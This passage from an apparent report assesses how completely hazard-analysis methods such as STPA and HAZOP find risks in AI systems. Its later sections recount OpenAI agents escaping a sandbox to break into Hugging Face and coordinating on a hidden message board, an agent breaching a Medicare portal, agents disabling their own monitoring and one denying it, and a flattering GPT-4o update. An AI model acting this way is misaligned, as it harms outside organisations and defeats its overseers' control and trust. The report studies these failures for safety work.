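These patterns are plausible, but nobody has yet shown that they occur. FRAM is meant for studying how people actually work, but the researchers had only documents about how work is supposed to happen. The method also assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, which might not be true of an AI model. The researchers report two further patterns that they dropped, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and one because it was an ordinary software quality problem.

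*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) also describes gradual decline. Its table lists ways people could lose control of an AI system, for other analysts to use as prompts in step 4, much like the guidewords in HAZOP. The table covers one simple arrangement, in which people oversee a system containing an AI, and only the period when the system is in use. It leaves out groups of AI agents, AI systems that help to control other systems, and the influence of management and regulators except as a source of rules.

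Several of the causes are organisational. The rules may be missing or out of date, or people may depend on the system too much to switch it off. They may also relax a precaution because they have been lucky and nothing has gone wrong yet. Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever the system changes, so that the company notices that its safeguards have weakened before an accident happens.

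One example applies the table to an imaginary intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. The loss is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is a plot that nobody identifies. All four types of unsafe control action apply. The human overseers might leave a poor system in service, update one that didn't need it, act too late, or return the system to service because they wrongly believe it is safe.

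The worked example starts with a list of only one loss, the bomb, but a row of the final table adds another, "people impacted by false alarms". The team seems not to have thought of the innocent people the system might flag until it worked through the details. STPA allows for this, since a team can revise its first step at any time, but the example shows how easily a careful group can start with too short a list.

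### Complete within the diagram

In the talk *STPA & AI Control*, Mylius (2025) presented STPA as a way for a team to be very confident that a safety case covers everything important. Leveson and Thomas write that analysts can use STPA to identify "unknown unknowns" early in development, and Google recommends it for the same purpose. Leveson and Thomas, who developed STPA, also report that it found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison.

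STPA can lead a team to hazards it hadn't thought of. Whether it can also show that none are left depends on the step. Mylius explains how to turn an STPA into a safety case. The argument is that the system is safe if the company prevents every loss, that it prevents a loss by preventing the hazards behind it, and so on down through the commands, the unsafe control actions and the loss scenarios. Each level has its own list, so claim 4 becomes a chain of smaller claims that each list is complete, and some of these are easier to support than others.

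The four types of unsafe control action are the most secure part of STPA's case for completeness. A controller either gives a command or doesn't, and a command that comes at the wrong time or lasts too long is a special case of giving a bad one. The types therefore cover every command in the diagram, but only by logic, in the same way that "misuse" and "not misuse" cover every case. The team still has to imagine the circumstances in which opening the payment records would be a mistake, and there could be hundreds.

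The diagram is less reliable. The control structure for the release manager included the head of product, the test team and the access system, but not the engineers who replaced version 7 with version 8. A team could still find the scenario by asking how the test results might be out of date, but would be much more likely to find it if the diagram included the engineers, with an arrow from them to the agent.

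STPA has one way to expose gaps in its own diagram. Falzone and Sloss explain that, in control theory, controlling anything requires a goal, a means of acting, a model of the system and a way to observe it. A command with no feedback, or a rule with no author, is therefore a visible gap in the diagram. Carlucci and colleagues found many of their 50 items this way, and neither a checklist nor an FMEA has a comparable test. However, the test can't reveal a controller or process that has left no trace in the diagram.

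STPA gives analysts the least support in choosing the losses and the system boundary, because that choice comes before every other step. Leveson and Thomas call a system "an abstraction conceived by the analyst" and let the stakeholders decide which losses count. In both studies of internal coding agents, all six losses are losses to the AI company, and neither list includes anyone's death. Mylius notes that a full analysis might consider other stakeholders, and Carlucci and colleagues deliberately treat society as a separate, higher-level system. Those limits are reasonable for a demonstration, but a safety case about events that kill 1,000 people would have to start with a different choice of losses and boundary. If a team failed to make that choice, the later steps of STPA would not correct the mistake.

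The login page example shows why the system boundary matters. Carlucci and colleagues did identify the individual flaw, since "Writes code containing security vulnerabilities" is one of the 22 unsafe control actions. But their system includes only the developer, which leaves out the ten thousand customers. A team that included the customers would have to ask who controls how many of them receive the same code, and what feedback would alert that person to a shared weakness. Probably nobody controls this, and STPA is good at finding missing controllers.

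A finished STPA is evidence that a team has searched its chosen control structure thoroughly, but it doesn't show that the structure contains every major pathway to harm. Researchers who have applied STPA to AI acknowledge this limit. Barrett and colleagues state that no hazard analysis method, including STPA, is guaranteed to find every hazard. Carlucci and colleagues call their results "exploratory rather than exhaustive" and expect that other analysts with the same documents would draw different diagrams and find different hazards.

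The two studies of coding agents produced different lists of losses and hazards. Each lists six losses, four of which roughly match: intellectual property, reputation, money and legal trouble. Mylius also lists lost research productivity and lost operating capacity, while Carlucci and colleagues list breaches of the company's ethical standards and the loss of human control over its systems. Mylius lists 18 hazards, and Carlucci and colleagues list eight. Some of the difference reflects the studies' different purposes and levels of detail, and Carlucci and colleagues had read Mylius's paper, so this isn't a controlled experiment. Still, Mylius's six losses don't include the loss of human control, which Carlucci and colleagues consider the most distinctive danger of using such agents inside a company.

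## How many hazards do these methods miss when they are tested?

When one study of a coding agent lists eight hazards and a study of a similar agent lists 18, both have probably missed some, but comparing the lists doesn't show how many. A miss rate is the number of hazards a team missed divided by the total number of hazards, which nobody knows. Researchers have to use a substitute for the total, usually another team's list, a record of accidents, or what operators learned from running the system.

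The substitute can be incomplete too, which tends to make a method look better than it is. Suppose the company with the email-and-code agent asks two teams to search for hazards. The first finds 30. The second finds 25, of which 20 are also on the first team's list. Measured against the second list, the first team missed 5 of 25, or 20%. But if both teams missed another 15 hazards, the true total is 50, and the first team missed 20, or 40%.

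Accidents can reveal hazards that analysts didn't imagine, but they can take many years to happen. Rushton, Gowers and colleagues surveyed ten offshore operators and warned in *Hazard and Operability Study of Offshore Installations* that "fifteen or so years" of satisfactory operation isn't enough to show that a design is free of serious problems. A hazard that causes an accident once in 1,000 years on average has a 98.5% chance of causing none in 15 years. A popular AI model builds up operating experience faster because millions of people use it at once, but its developer may replace it within months.

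### A Danish distillation unit

Taylor, who wanted analysts to know which types of hazard they had yet to investigate, also tried to measure how many they found. Taylor, Hansen and colleagues (1982), in *Risk analysis of a distillation unit*, describe an experiment at the chemical company Grindsted Products. The company was building a unit to separate methanol, which is flammable and poisonous, from another product. A small team applied several methods to the design in turn and kept track of what each one added:

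| Analysis | Approximate person-hours | Share of known hazards found so far |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | 25 | 35% |
| Action error analysis | 45 | 99% |
| Hazard tree | 1.5 | 99.5% |
| Safety officer's checks | 24 | 100% |

In action error analysis, the team takes each step of the operating instructions and asks what would happen if the operator did it too early, too late, not at all, or to the wrong equipment. The hazard tree was a checklist based on about 2,000 accident reports.

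There were about 200 known hazards, so the HAZOP found roughly 70. The number of design changes gives a similar ratio, with 12 resulting from the HAZOP and 23 from the action error analysis. However, this was not HAZOP at its best, because the main meeting took one day and nobody had written the operating procedures yet. Many of the hazards it missed involved someone opening a valve by mistake or forgetting to close it, which is hard to spot on a drawing that doesn't show who opens which valve when. A HAZOP of the agent's email tool could have the same weakness if the team had a diagram of the tool but no description of the order of the agent's steps. The team might never consider that the agent could send a contract before the customer has finished editing it.

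The last row is 100% by definition, because the team used everything it had found as the total. When engineers started up the plant, they found about 20 more hazards that nobody could have identified from the diagrams. One was a drain positioned so that hot water would hit another pipe and splash the operator. With these included, the desk analyses had found about 90% of the hazards, and the HAZOP alone about 32%. These figures were still provisional, because Taylor and colleagues were writing just after start-up and thought that only several years of operation would show how well the analysis had worked.

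Taylor and colleagues also came across a simple way to find more hazards. An earlier HAZOP, for a reactor that the company never built, had covered some similar distillation equipment and recorded nine possible disturbances in it. For the second HAZOP, the team printed a list of common causes on its worksheets and recorded 19. The team had also gained practice in the meantime, so the list may not account for the whole increase. Taylor and colleagues thought it helped most towards the end of a long analysis, when people become less imaginative and patient.

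### Checking against accidents

The Finnish study *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions* (Suokas and Pyy, 1988) tested the methods against 51 incidents from seven process plants and another 18 from a database. Suokas and Pyy judged which of the contributing factors analysts would have identified if they had applied HAZOP, FMEA, action error analysis or Management Oversight and Risk Tree to the whole plant.

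The overall score was 0.55, so the methods would have caught little more than half of the contributors. They scored 0.66 for physical equipment, 0.49 for human actions and 0.33 for management and information. Maintenance errors, design errors and operators' misreadings of what the plant was doing were especially hard to identify.

These scores are the researchers' judgements of what hypothetical analyses would have found. The researchers knew how each incident had happened, and hindsight can make a hazard seem easier to find than it would have been, so the true scores may well be lower. The weak result for management and information matters for AI because the release manager who trusts an outdated test result falls in that category. STPA looks for this kind of problem, but it didn't exist in 1988, so the Finnish figures don't measure how well it would have done.

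The share of hazards a method is found to miss can depend on the reference list. In an earlier dissertation, *On the reliability and validity of safety analysis* (1985), Suokas tested HAZOP and a method for workplace accidents against both other analysts' findings and actual accidents. *Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports that HAZOP found 89% of the hazards that it was designed to find and that the various methods had identified between them, but only 71% of those in accident reports. A gap like this would be expected if analysts using different methods tend to overlook the same hazards. A safety team that checks its list only against other teams' lists could therefore be too confident in it.

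Suokas partly blamed the way people search with these methods, which relies on rules of thumb rather than a fixed procedure that gives everyone the same answer. According to Caseley and colleagues, the most experienced analyst in one of the case studies found the fewest hazards.

Reviewers can look for weaknesses in the hazard search itself. In the 1990 dissertation *The quality assessment of safety analysis*, Rouhiainen developed a checklist for judging how well a team had done a safety analysis. The checklist revealed deficiencies, which Rouhiainen compared with incidents and accidents from the activity concerned. A reviewer of an AI safety case could use something similar, but only if the developer had kept good records. Rushton and colleagues found that some offshore operators wrote down only the HAZOP items that called for action, so their records don't show which other hazards the team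 considered.

### Different teams, different lists

Two contractors competed to supply the UK Ministry of Defence with the same equipment for a land vehicle, which gave the ministry an unusual chance to compare two teams. Both worked from the same user requirements and safety standard, and they spent 344 and 350 hours on related safety tasks. Caseley and colleagues had independent safety auditors compare the two lists of hazards halfway through the assessment and again at the end. The second auditor didn't see the first one's results.

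At the halfway point, one contractor had found 45 hazards and the other 33, but they shared only 22, so most of the 56 hazards they had found between them were on only one list. By the end, they had 40 and 41 hazards and shared 35, so each had found almost 90% of the combined list of 46. This large improvement is a reason not to judge a hazard search by its first draft. However, the combined list can't include any hazard that both contractors missed.

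Some of the disagreement came from differences between the two designs, and some from the wording. An auditor could easily match "Exposure to excessive noise" with "High audible noise level". Matching was harder when one contractor had written "Human error" and the other had separate entries for stress, poor training and poor manuals. Some of the real omissions were surprisingly ordinary hazards, such as excessive vibration, which one contractor left out, and inadequate ventilation, which the other left out.

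The Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy, reports closer agreement. At several sites, it had two equally expert teams carry out a HAZOP of the same unit. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed 5% of the major accident scenarios that the other found. This is a brief account of the Institute's own experiments, so it deserves less weight than the defence comparison. Still, it suggests that good teams may agree more about major accidents than about hazards in general.

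A European project found the same pattern on a larger scale. Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from different countries analysed one ammonia storage plant with a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten pressurised tanks, pipelines, and places to unload ships and lorries. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) report in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that all seven identified the most important accidents, though their scenarios differed substantially in detail. In *EU Advances in identifying sources of uncertainty in risk analyses*, they add that no two teams used exactly the same method and that each selected some scenarios that others left out.

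This is the most encouraging result in the literature on hazard identification, but it doesn't transfer easily to AI. The plant held one dangerous substance in a known set of tanks and pipes, and the teams looked for ways it could escape and harm people outside the site. They all had the same documents and answers from the plant's staff. The project also left out any detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, where the Finnish methods did worst. Lauridsen and colleagues caution in a footnote that the agreement would be misleading if applied to accident prevention, because the methods differ greatly in how well they identify hazards and the measures that would prevent them.

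Seven AI safety teams would probably all list help with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as hazards. Their agreement would be weak evidence that they had found the main pathways within each class, just as people can agree that a tank might burst without having thought of the reasons it could.

The teams agreed much less about probabilities. For a break at the arm that unloads lorries, estimates ranged from about once in 270 years to once in nearly seven million years. Lauridsen and colleagues also recall an earlier European exercise on system reliability, in which each team's stated margin of error was much narrower than the spread between teams, so the teams were more confident than their disagreement justified. That exercise concerned numbers, but a team's confidence that its hazard list is complete deserves the same suspicion.

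### Does STPA find more?

Leveson and Thomas report that STPA has beaten the older methods in every comparison, but the independent evidence is more mixed. In a controlled experiment in the winter of 2014–15 at the University of Stuttgart, 21 bachelor's and master's students applied STPA, fault trees and FMEA to three systems (a train door controller, an aircraft collision-avoidance system and a car's anti-lock brakes) and wrote down the software safety requirements they identified.

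The methods differed significantly in effectiveness and efficiency. STPA led students to a wider range of requirements, but it took beginners longer. Students didn't rate the methods significantly differently on applicability, understandability or ease of use. The wider range of requirements counts in STPA's favour, though the experiment was small and tested novices on well-known systems. It also measured software requirements, where STPA should have an advantage over methods designed for failing parts.

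In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system and found that they gave similar results. One case study can't show how the methods compare in general, especially since the results depend on the analysts as well as the method, but this one makes it hard to believe that STPA always finds much more than FMEA.

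Most of these comparisons count items, but a longer list isn't necessarily better. Taylor and colleagues therefore distinguished two measures of completeness, the share of hazards found and the share of the expected loss that those hazards account for. Suppose a system has 50 hazards, of which 49 cause an average of one death per century each and the last causes 51. A team that finds the 49 has found 98% of the hazards but only 49% of the risk. The second measure is the relevant one for a claim that no *major* pathway is missing, but the figures for the distillation unit, the Finnish incidents and the defence contractors are all shares of items.

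Listing more hazards can also mean more false alarms. Taylor and colleagues called the share of identified hazards that turn out to be real "discrimination", and put it at about 90% for the distillation unit. A method that found a few extra hazards but also reported hundreds of false ones might leave a team less safe, because whoever has to investigate them all may become careless.

Two teams that list the same hazard may still disagree about its severity. The defence contractors gave 23 of their 35 shared hazards the same severity. For two of the others, one contractor rated the hazard "negligible" and the other rated it "catastrophic". Most of the disagreements had a reasonable explanation, such as one design using more toxic materials. But if a team wrongly dismisses a hazard it has listed, that hazard can do as much damage as if the team had missed it.

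### The loss of Nimrod XV230

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod maritime patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, attributes the fire to leaking fuel that ignited on the exposed, hot cross-feed pipe, and calls this a purely technical failure.

BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence project team compiled the aircraft's safety case in 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. After the crash, the government ordered an independent review, which Haddon-Cave led. The review, published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had "missed the key dangers" (quoted in Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*).

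The safety case listed the fire risk from the hot duct as Hazard H73. Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230* reports the review's finding that the ministry's team categorised this risk as "Tolerable" when it plainly was not. A count of identified hazards would therefore have included the one that destroyed the aircraft.

The hazard was on the Nimrod's list, but the people responsible for the safety case did not recognise how dangerous it was, so the Nimrod isn't a clean example of an unknown unknown. The company with the email-and-code agent made a similar mistake when it rated its agent's bad code as a minor bug.

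The review found several missed chances to catch the error. The ministry's team hadn't read BAE Systems' reports carefully or otherwise checked its work, and hadn't properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case. Human Factors 101 describes a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for so long, which turned the safety case into a paperwork exercise. This version of the aircraft had entered service in 1979, so it had been operating for far longer than the fifteen years that Rushton and colleagues considered insufficient.

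The team at the Danish distillation unit nearly overlooked a known hazard in a similar way. During final testing, it realised that one fault in the control system could open the valve at the bottom of the heated vessel at any time and release boiling methanol. The team found from its old worksheets that it had identified the problem in general form months earlier, but the note was ambiguous and a partial fix had made the problem look solved. A simple check of the equipment at the boundary of the analysis revealed it again. Taylor and colleagues concluded that a team should reanalyse every solution, which would also be a good rule for an AI company that has just added a safeguard.

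### Language models as analysts

A language model can suggest thousands of possible hazards, and Diemert and Weber's 2023 experiment with ChatGPT gave some reason to think the suggestions would be useful. But a list of 20 suggestions can be useful because of one good idea and still leave out the worst hazard. Frontier models are also much more capable now, so results from 2023 are a poor guide to what current models would miss.

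Carlucci and colleagues used a model to draft loss scenarios in 2026, which raises the same problem. Checking the drafts can remove false alarms, but it doesn't reveal what the model left out. Neither exercise measured omissions the way Suokas or Taylor and colleagues did, by comparing the results with a separate reference list.

Such a test would need a list of hazards that the model hasn't seen. The hazards of the Danish distillation unit would be a poor choice, because the report has been public for decades and may be in the model's training data. An AI company could use its own unpublished incidents instead. It would give the model the design documents as they stood before each incident, ask it to list the hazards, and count how many of the incident's causes were on the list. A human team with the same documents and a similar budget would provide a comparison.

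The company should count false alarms too. If a model generates 1,000 possible hazards and 100 are real, analysts have to dismiss the other 900. At five minutes each, that takes 75 hours, three times as long as the HAZOP of the distillation unit. By the end, a tired analyst might dismiss a real hazard.

Ten runs of the same model would be less independent than ten teams because the runs would share the same training. They could all miss the same hazard, so their agreement would be weak evidence that the list was complete. Adding a human team or a model from another developer would make the comparison more informative, although models trained on similar text may still miss some of the same hazards.

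## Did developers' hazard lists anticipate the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026?

The Nimrod's safety case listed the hazard that destroyed the aircraft, but someone who heard only about the fire could easily have assumed that nobody had thought of it. The same mistake is possible with AI incidents. One way to avoid it is to take each incident, find what the developer had published beforehand, and sort it into one of four groups:

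- **Absent category:** the published list has no class of hazard that covers the incident.
- **Absent pathway:** the class is on the list, but the route to this incident isn't.
- **Underrated pathway:** the route is on the list, and the developer judged it unlikely or under control.
- **Insufficient record:** the public documents don't settle the question.

Hazard identification fails when a category or pathway is missing from the list. Underrating a pathway that somebody had already identified is a failure of control, which a longer list would not have prevented.

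Broadly worded entries make it hard to judge whether a hazard list anticipated an incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, for example, defines loss of control partly as "the inability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", which covers almost any misbehaving agent. A fairer standard is whether an engineer could have used the entry to design a specific test or safeguard before the incident.

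### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering. The updated model praised bad ideas and encouraged some users' anger or impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company said it had changed the rewards used in training, partly by adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that these changes had weakened a signal that limited flattery.

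Ten days before the release, OpenAI had published a new version of its Preparedness Framework that no longer tracked persuasion. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company had stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI explained that persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm, which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It planned to keep studying models' "persuasive and relational capabilities" outside the framework.

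Judged by the framework alone, GPT-4o's flattery falls into an absent category, though OpenAI had deliberately left persuasion out. Keeping it on the list might not have helped much, because OpenAI discussed persuasion mainly in terms of political campaigns and influence operations, and nobody was using the model's flattery for either.

However, the February 2025 edition of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic. OpenAI had therefore identified the hazard, but it acknowledged after the update that none of the tests it used to approve a release had tracked sycophancy. A safety case based only on the framework would have left out a hazard that other people at the company had already written down.

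### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a hacking test escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the answers. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI linked it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and copied some private test material into a public dataset. In an update to its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) said the models had also used accounts on four other services. The incident didn't affect OpenAI's customer data.

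Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI attributes the activity partly to the test. The company's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked. Most already had the correct answer but kept going for days because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it. The grader didn't check this, so the intrusion gained them nothing.

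A HAZOP team might have found part of this by applying the guideword "no" to the intent "the agent finds the solution" and asking what a very persistent agent does when no solution exists, though that question is easier to think of in hindsight.

OpenAI had listed escape from a sandbox, the isolated computer on which a model's code runs, more than a year before the incident. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned about models that could "bypass OpenAI's technical safeguards constraining model activity, such as sandboxing or monitoring services". That warning was specific enough for an engineer to design a test from it. OpenAI wrote after the incident that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox, but the agents used unknown flaws in other software. The escape was therefore an underrated pathway.

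The agents' cooperation looks like a pathway absent from the 2025 framework. By sharing discoveries on an improvised message board, the agents became more capable as a group than any single agent. The framework does mention a model "colluding with oversight models", meaning the AI systems that check its work, but that description doesn't easily extend to separate test runs helping one another.

OpenAI's response supports that reading. In late May, one internal team saw an agent using the message board and also saw some forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage, and the security team closed a known route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected service. The rebuild also wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, because the people in charge of the response didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered.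 The tests resumed and the agents set up a new board within days.

### Looking in the wrong place

OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, a day before the agents found the credentials they used against Hugging Face. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), states that in tests the two larger models were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets". Agents running on the largest, GPT-5.6 Sol, took part in the intrusion. This doesn't quite refute the statement, because the unreleased research model carried out most of the attack, and people can disagree about whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. But the card would have led readers to expect less than what happened that week.

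The card gives three main pathways to catastrophe through hacking: an attack on industrial control systems, malware that spreads by itself, and a multibillion-dollar intrusion into the banking system. OpenAI analysed all three by asking what holds human attackers back and whether the model would remove that obstacle. Those questions are reasonable for assessing misuse, but they don't cover a model that attacks a company because it is stuck on a test.

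OpenAI also looked for misbehaviour by the model itself by replaying past internal coding work with GPT-5.6 Sol in place of the earlier model. It found that Sol was more likely to go beyond what users intended. In one real case, Sol needed access to some cloud files, searched hidden folders for stored credentials, and copied them to another machine without permission. The agents did something similar on a larger scale in July. OpenAI had found the behaviour in ordinary coding work, but the intrusion came from a hacking test in which it had switched off several safeguards to measure the models' full ability.

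So the list included the general hazard and some of the behaviour, but not the setting. Ziosi and colleagues had criticised developers for this kind of inattention to context. OpenAI later found that changing the setting to include the instructions and surrounding software it uses for ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test by a factor of more than 100.

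OpenAI presents the incident largely as a failure to extend existing protections. It used monitors that read models' written reasoning in many of its training runs, but did not run them on these tests. OpenAI writes that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This may be somewhat optimistic, because the comparison uses the monitoring OpenAI had in August, after it had used hindsight from the investigation to make its monitor better at spotting these kinds of behaviour.

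### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government website three weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, but nobody at the company knew yet. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government said the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). Prime minister Anthony Albanese called the breach unacceptable. The breach may also have compromised three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*).

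Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post based on press reports and OpenAI's account, dates the breach to 18 June. OpenAI found it in mid-August, when the Hugging Face incident led it to review older training and test activity. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, in an email to a public inbox. OpenAI said it had wanted to finish its investigation first, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

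The Frontier Governance Framework was three weeks old on the day of the breach. Its hacking category covers "enabling" large attacks, mainly by helping malicious people carry them out more easily or do more damage. Its loss-of-control category includes a model that evades its developer's controls, or that acts on its own in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Taking non-public files might count as theft, but breaking into a computer isn't on that list of crimes. The framework applies only "in some cases" to models used inside the company.

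The 2025 framework comes closer. It describes a model that carries out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. But OpenAI put this in a research category because it considered the threat model too immature for full tracking. It also had in mind attacks big enough to cause severe harm. An engineer could have combined these entries and asked what would happen if a model in one of the company's own runs broke into a stranger's website. But they would have had to come up with the small scale, the uninvolved victim and the two months without detection on their own.

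That tentatively makes the Medicare breach an absent pathway, but the classification depends on how the agent reached the internet. If it escaped from a sandbox, OpenAI had listed that pathway and underrated it. If OpenAI had given it internet access for its task, the pathway OpenAI failed to list is an agent misusing access it was supposed to have.

### A mistaken boundary at Anthropic

Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their models got into real organisations' systems during tests (eWeek, *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In Anthropic's case, a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to real systems, which the model mistook for part of an isolated exercise (Sancho, *The Next AI Safety Challenge Isn't Intelligence, it's Authority*, 2026).

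None of the nine pathways in Anthropic's 2025 pilot report fits this incident well. They involve a model that works against the company or a government, whereas the model in this incident thought it was following its instructions. But the report covers only sabotage, so Anthropic may have listed this hazard elsewhere.

Sancho, who works for a security company, concludes that neither OpenAI's models nor Anthropic's had malicious intent, and that the failures lay in the environments around them. If so, the remedy is better control over what an agent can reach, and hazard lists matter less. This explanation fits Anthropic's case better than OpenAI's. In August, after Sancho's article came out, OpenAI reported that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training had then reinforced them.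 A team that had listed "training rewards the model for escaping" as a pathway could have looked for that trend in May.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. Radar Digital's *OpenAI agents disable internal safety mechanisms* (2026) reports that both happened that month and involved GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. The agents were doing coding tasks inside the company, and OpenAI didn't rate the incidents among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent later denied what it had done. The cause was still unknown two days after the disclosure, according to Zorz's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out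 of being monitored* (2026).

The October incidents are the easiest to classify. Three months earlier, OpenAI had defined a severity level for misbehaviour that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as "disabling monitoring systems". GPT-5.6 Sol reached this level more often than its predecessor, both in replayed coding work and in real use inside the company, though OpenAI said the absolute rates remained low. The October incidents involved later models in the same setting. They count as an underrated pathway, and are about as clear a public example as there could be of a failure to control an identified hazard.

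A low rate isn't very reassuring when a company uses its agents heavily. If an agent disables a monitor in one coding session out of 100,000, a company that runs 20,000 sessions a day will have an incident every five days on average.

A more general form of the hazard had been on the list even longer. The 2025 framework has a research category called "Undermining Safeguards", which includes deception and sabotage of the safeguards. If a model is highly capable in any tracked area, OpenAI requires the argument for its safeguards to hold up even when the model tends to undermine them. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic on the forum LessWrong welcomed the new category but worried that models would undermine safeguards and that "this might be hard to notice".

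### What the sorting can bear

The Hugging Face intrusion needs two rows, because OpenAI had anticipated one part of it and not the other.

| Incident | Closest earlier entry | Group | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Persuasion, dropped from the framework; sycophancy, in the Model Spec | Absent category on one list, underrated on the other | Control |
| Medicare portal, June 2026 | Loss of control; attacks without human direction | Absent pathway (tentative) | Identification |
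| Hugging Face, July 2026: the escape | Bypassing sandboxes | Underrated pathway | Control |
| Hugging Face, July 2026: the cooperation | Collusion with oversight models | Absent pathway | Identification |
| Weakened monitoring, October 2026 | Disabling monitoring systems | Underrated pathway | Control |

OpenAI had a category somewhere for each of these incidents. It was less successful at identifying pathways, which safety teams spend most of their time on, and several of the hazards it did identify still got past its controls. If this pattern holds more widely, completeness isn't the weakest part of a safety case for a current model. A reviewer who looked only for missing hazards would not have examined the sandbox and the monitors.

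The pattern is limited evidence because all the sorted incidents come from one company, which has published both detailed hazard lists and detailed accounts of its failures. A developer that published neither would have no rows in the table, whether or not it was safe.

Judging the lists in hindsight also makes them look more complete, because once an incident has happened it is easy to search a long document for a phrase that matches it and ignore the rest. For example, a generous reading of "colluding with oversight models" would change the verdict on the agents' cooperation. A fairer method would be to ask people who haven't heard of an incident to read the earlier document and write down what they would test, then check whether any of their tests would have caught it.

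Private documents could change some verdicts in the opposite direction. The system card is a public summary of a longer internal report, and OpenAI keeps some of its threat models secret because they could help attackers. A pathway missing from the published list may have been on the private one, in which case the failure was again one of control.

The sample also leaves out every incident that nobody noticed or disclosed. This probably makes the lists look more complete than they are, because developers build their monitoring around the hazards they have listed and are more likely to notice incidents involving them. Detection can also depend heavily on luck, as with the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found only because investigators went back through old records after a different incident.

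None of these incidents came close to a catastrophe. The lower of the thresholds in OpenAI's two frameworks is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so it is reasonable that the frameworks leave out a break-in at a statistics website. But an agent that can get into a statistics portal unnoticed might use the same route to get into something more dangerous, and a team that records only catastrophes would not list that route until it had led to one.

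## Can the risk from unlisted hazards be estimated?

Incidents tell a developer about some of the hazards missing from its list, but a safety case also has to allow for hazards that haven't caused an incident yet. The total risk therefore has two parts:

total risk = listed risk + remainder.

The remainder is the risk from every hazard and pathway that the team left out. A team that reports the sum of its listed risks as the total implicitly sets the remainder to zero. If the email-and-code agent's company reports the 6 × 10⁻⁸ a year from its three listed hazards as the whole risk, it is claiming that no unlisted hazard could ever cause an event with 1,000 deaths. Nobody on the team would defend that claim, but the team needs a basis for any other estimate.

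### Counting hazards by their overlap

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and fishing again. If half of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, works the same way with two teams' lists of hazards in place of the two catches.

Suppose one team finds 40 hazards in the agent and another finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's hazards. If it also found two-thirds of all the hazards there are, its 40 hazards are two-thirds of the total:

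N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60,

where n₁ and n₂ are the lengths of the two lists and m is the number of hazards they share. The teams found 50 different hazards between them, so about 10 remain unseen.

Caseley and colleagues applied this formula to the two defence contractors' hazard lists. At the halfway point, it gave an estimate of 67.5 hazards, when the contractors had found 56 between them. At the end, it gave about 47, when they had found 46. The halfway result was a useful warning that at least 11 hazards were probably still missing. The final result is harder to interpret because the estimated total had fallen by about 20, and more searching doesn't reduce the number of hazards that exist. The contractors had revised their lists and a different auditor had matched the entries, so wording probably accounts for part of the fall. If the second auditor had accepted 30 matches instead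 of 35, the final estimate would have been 55.

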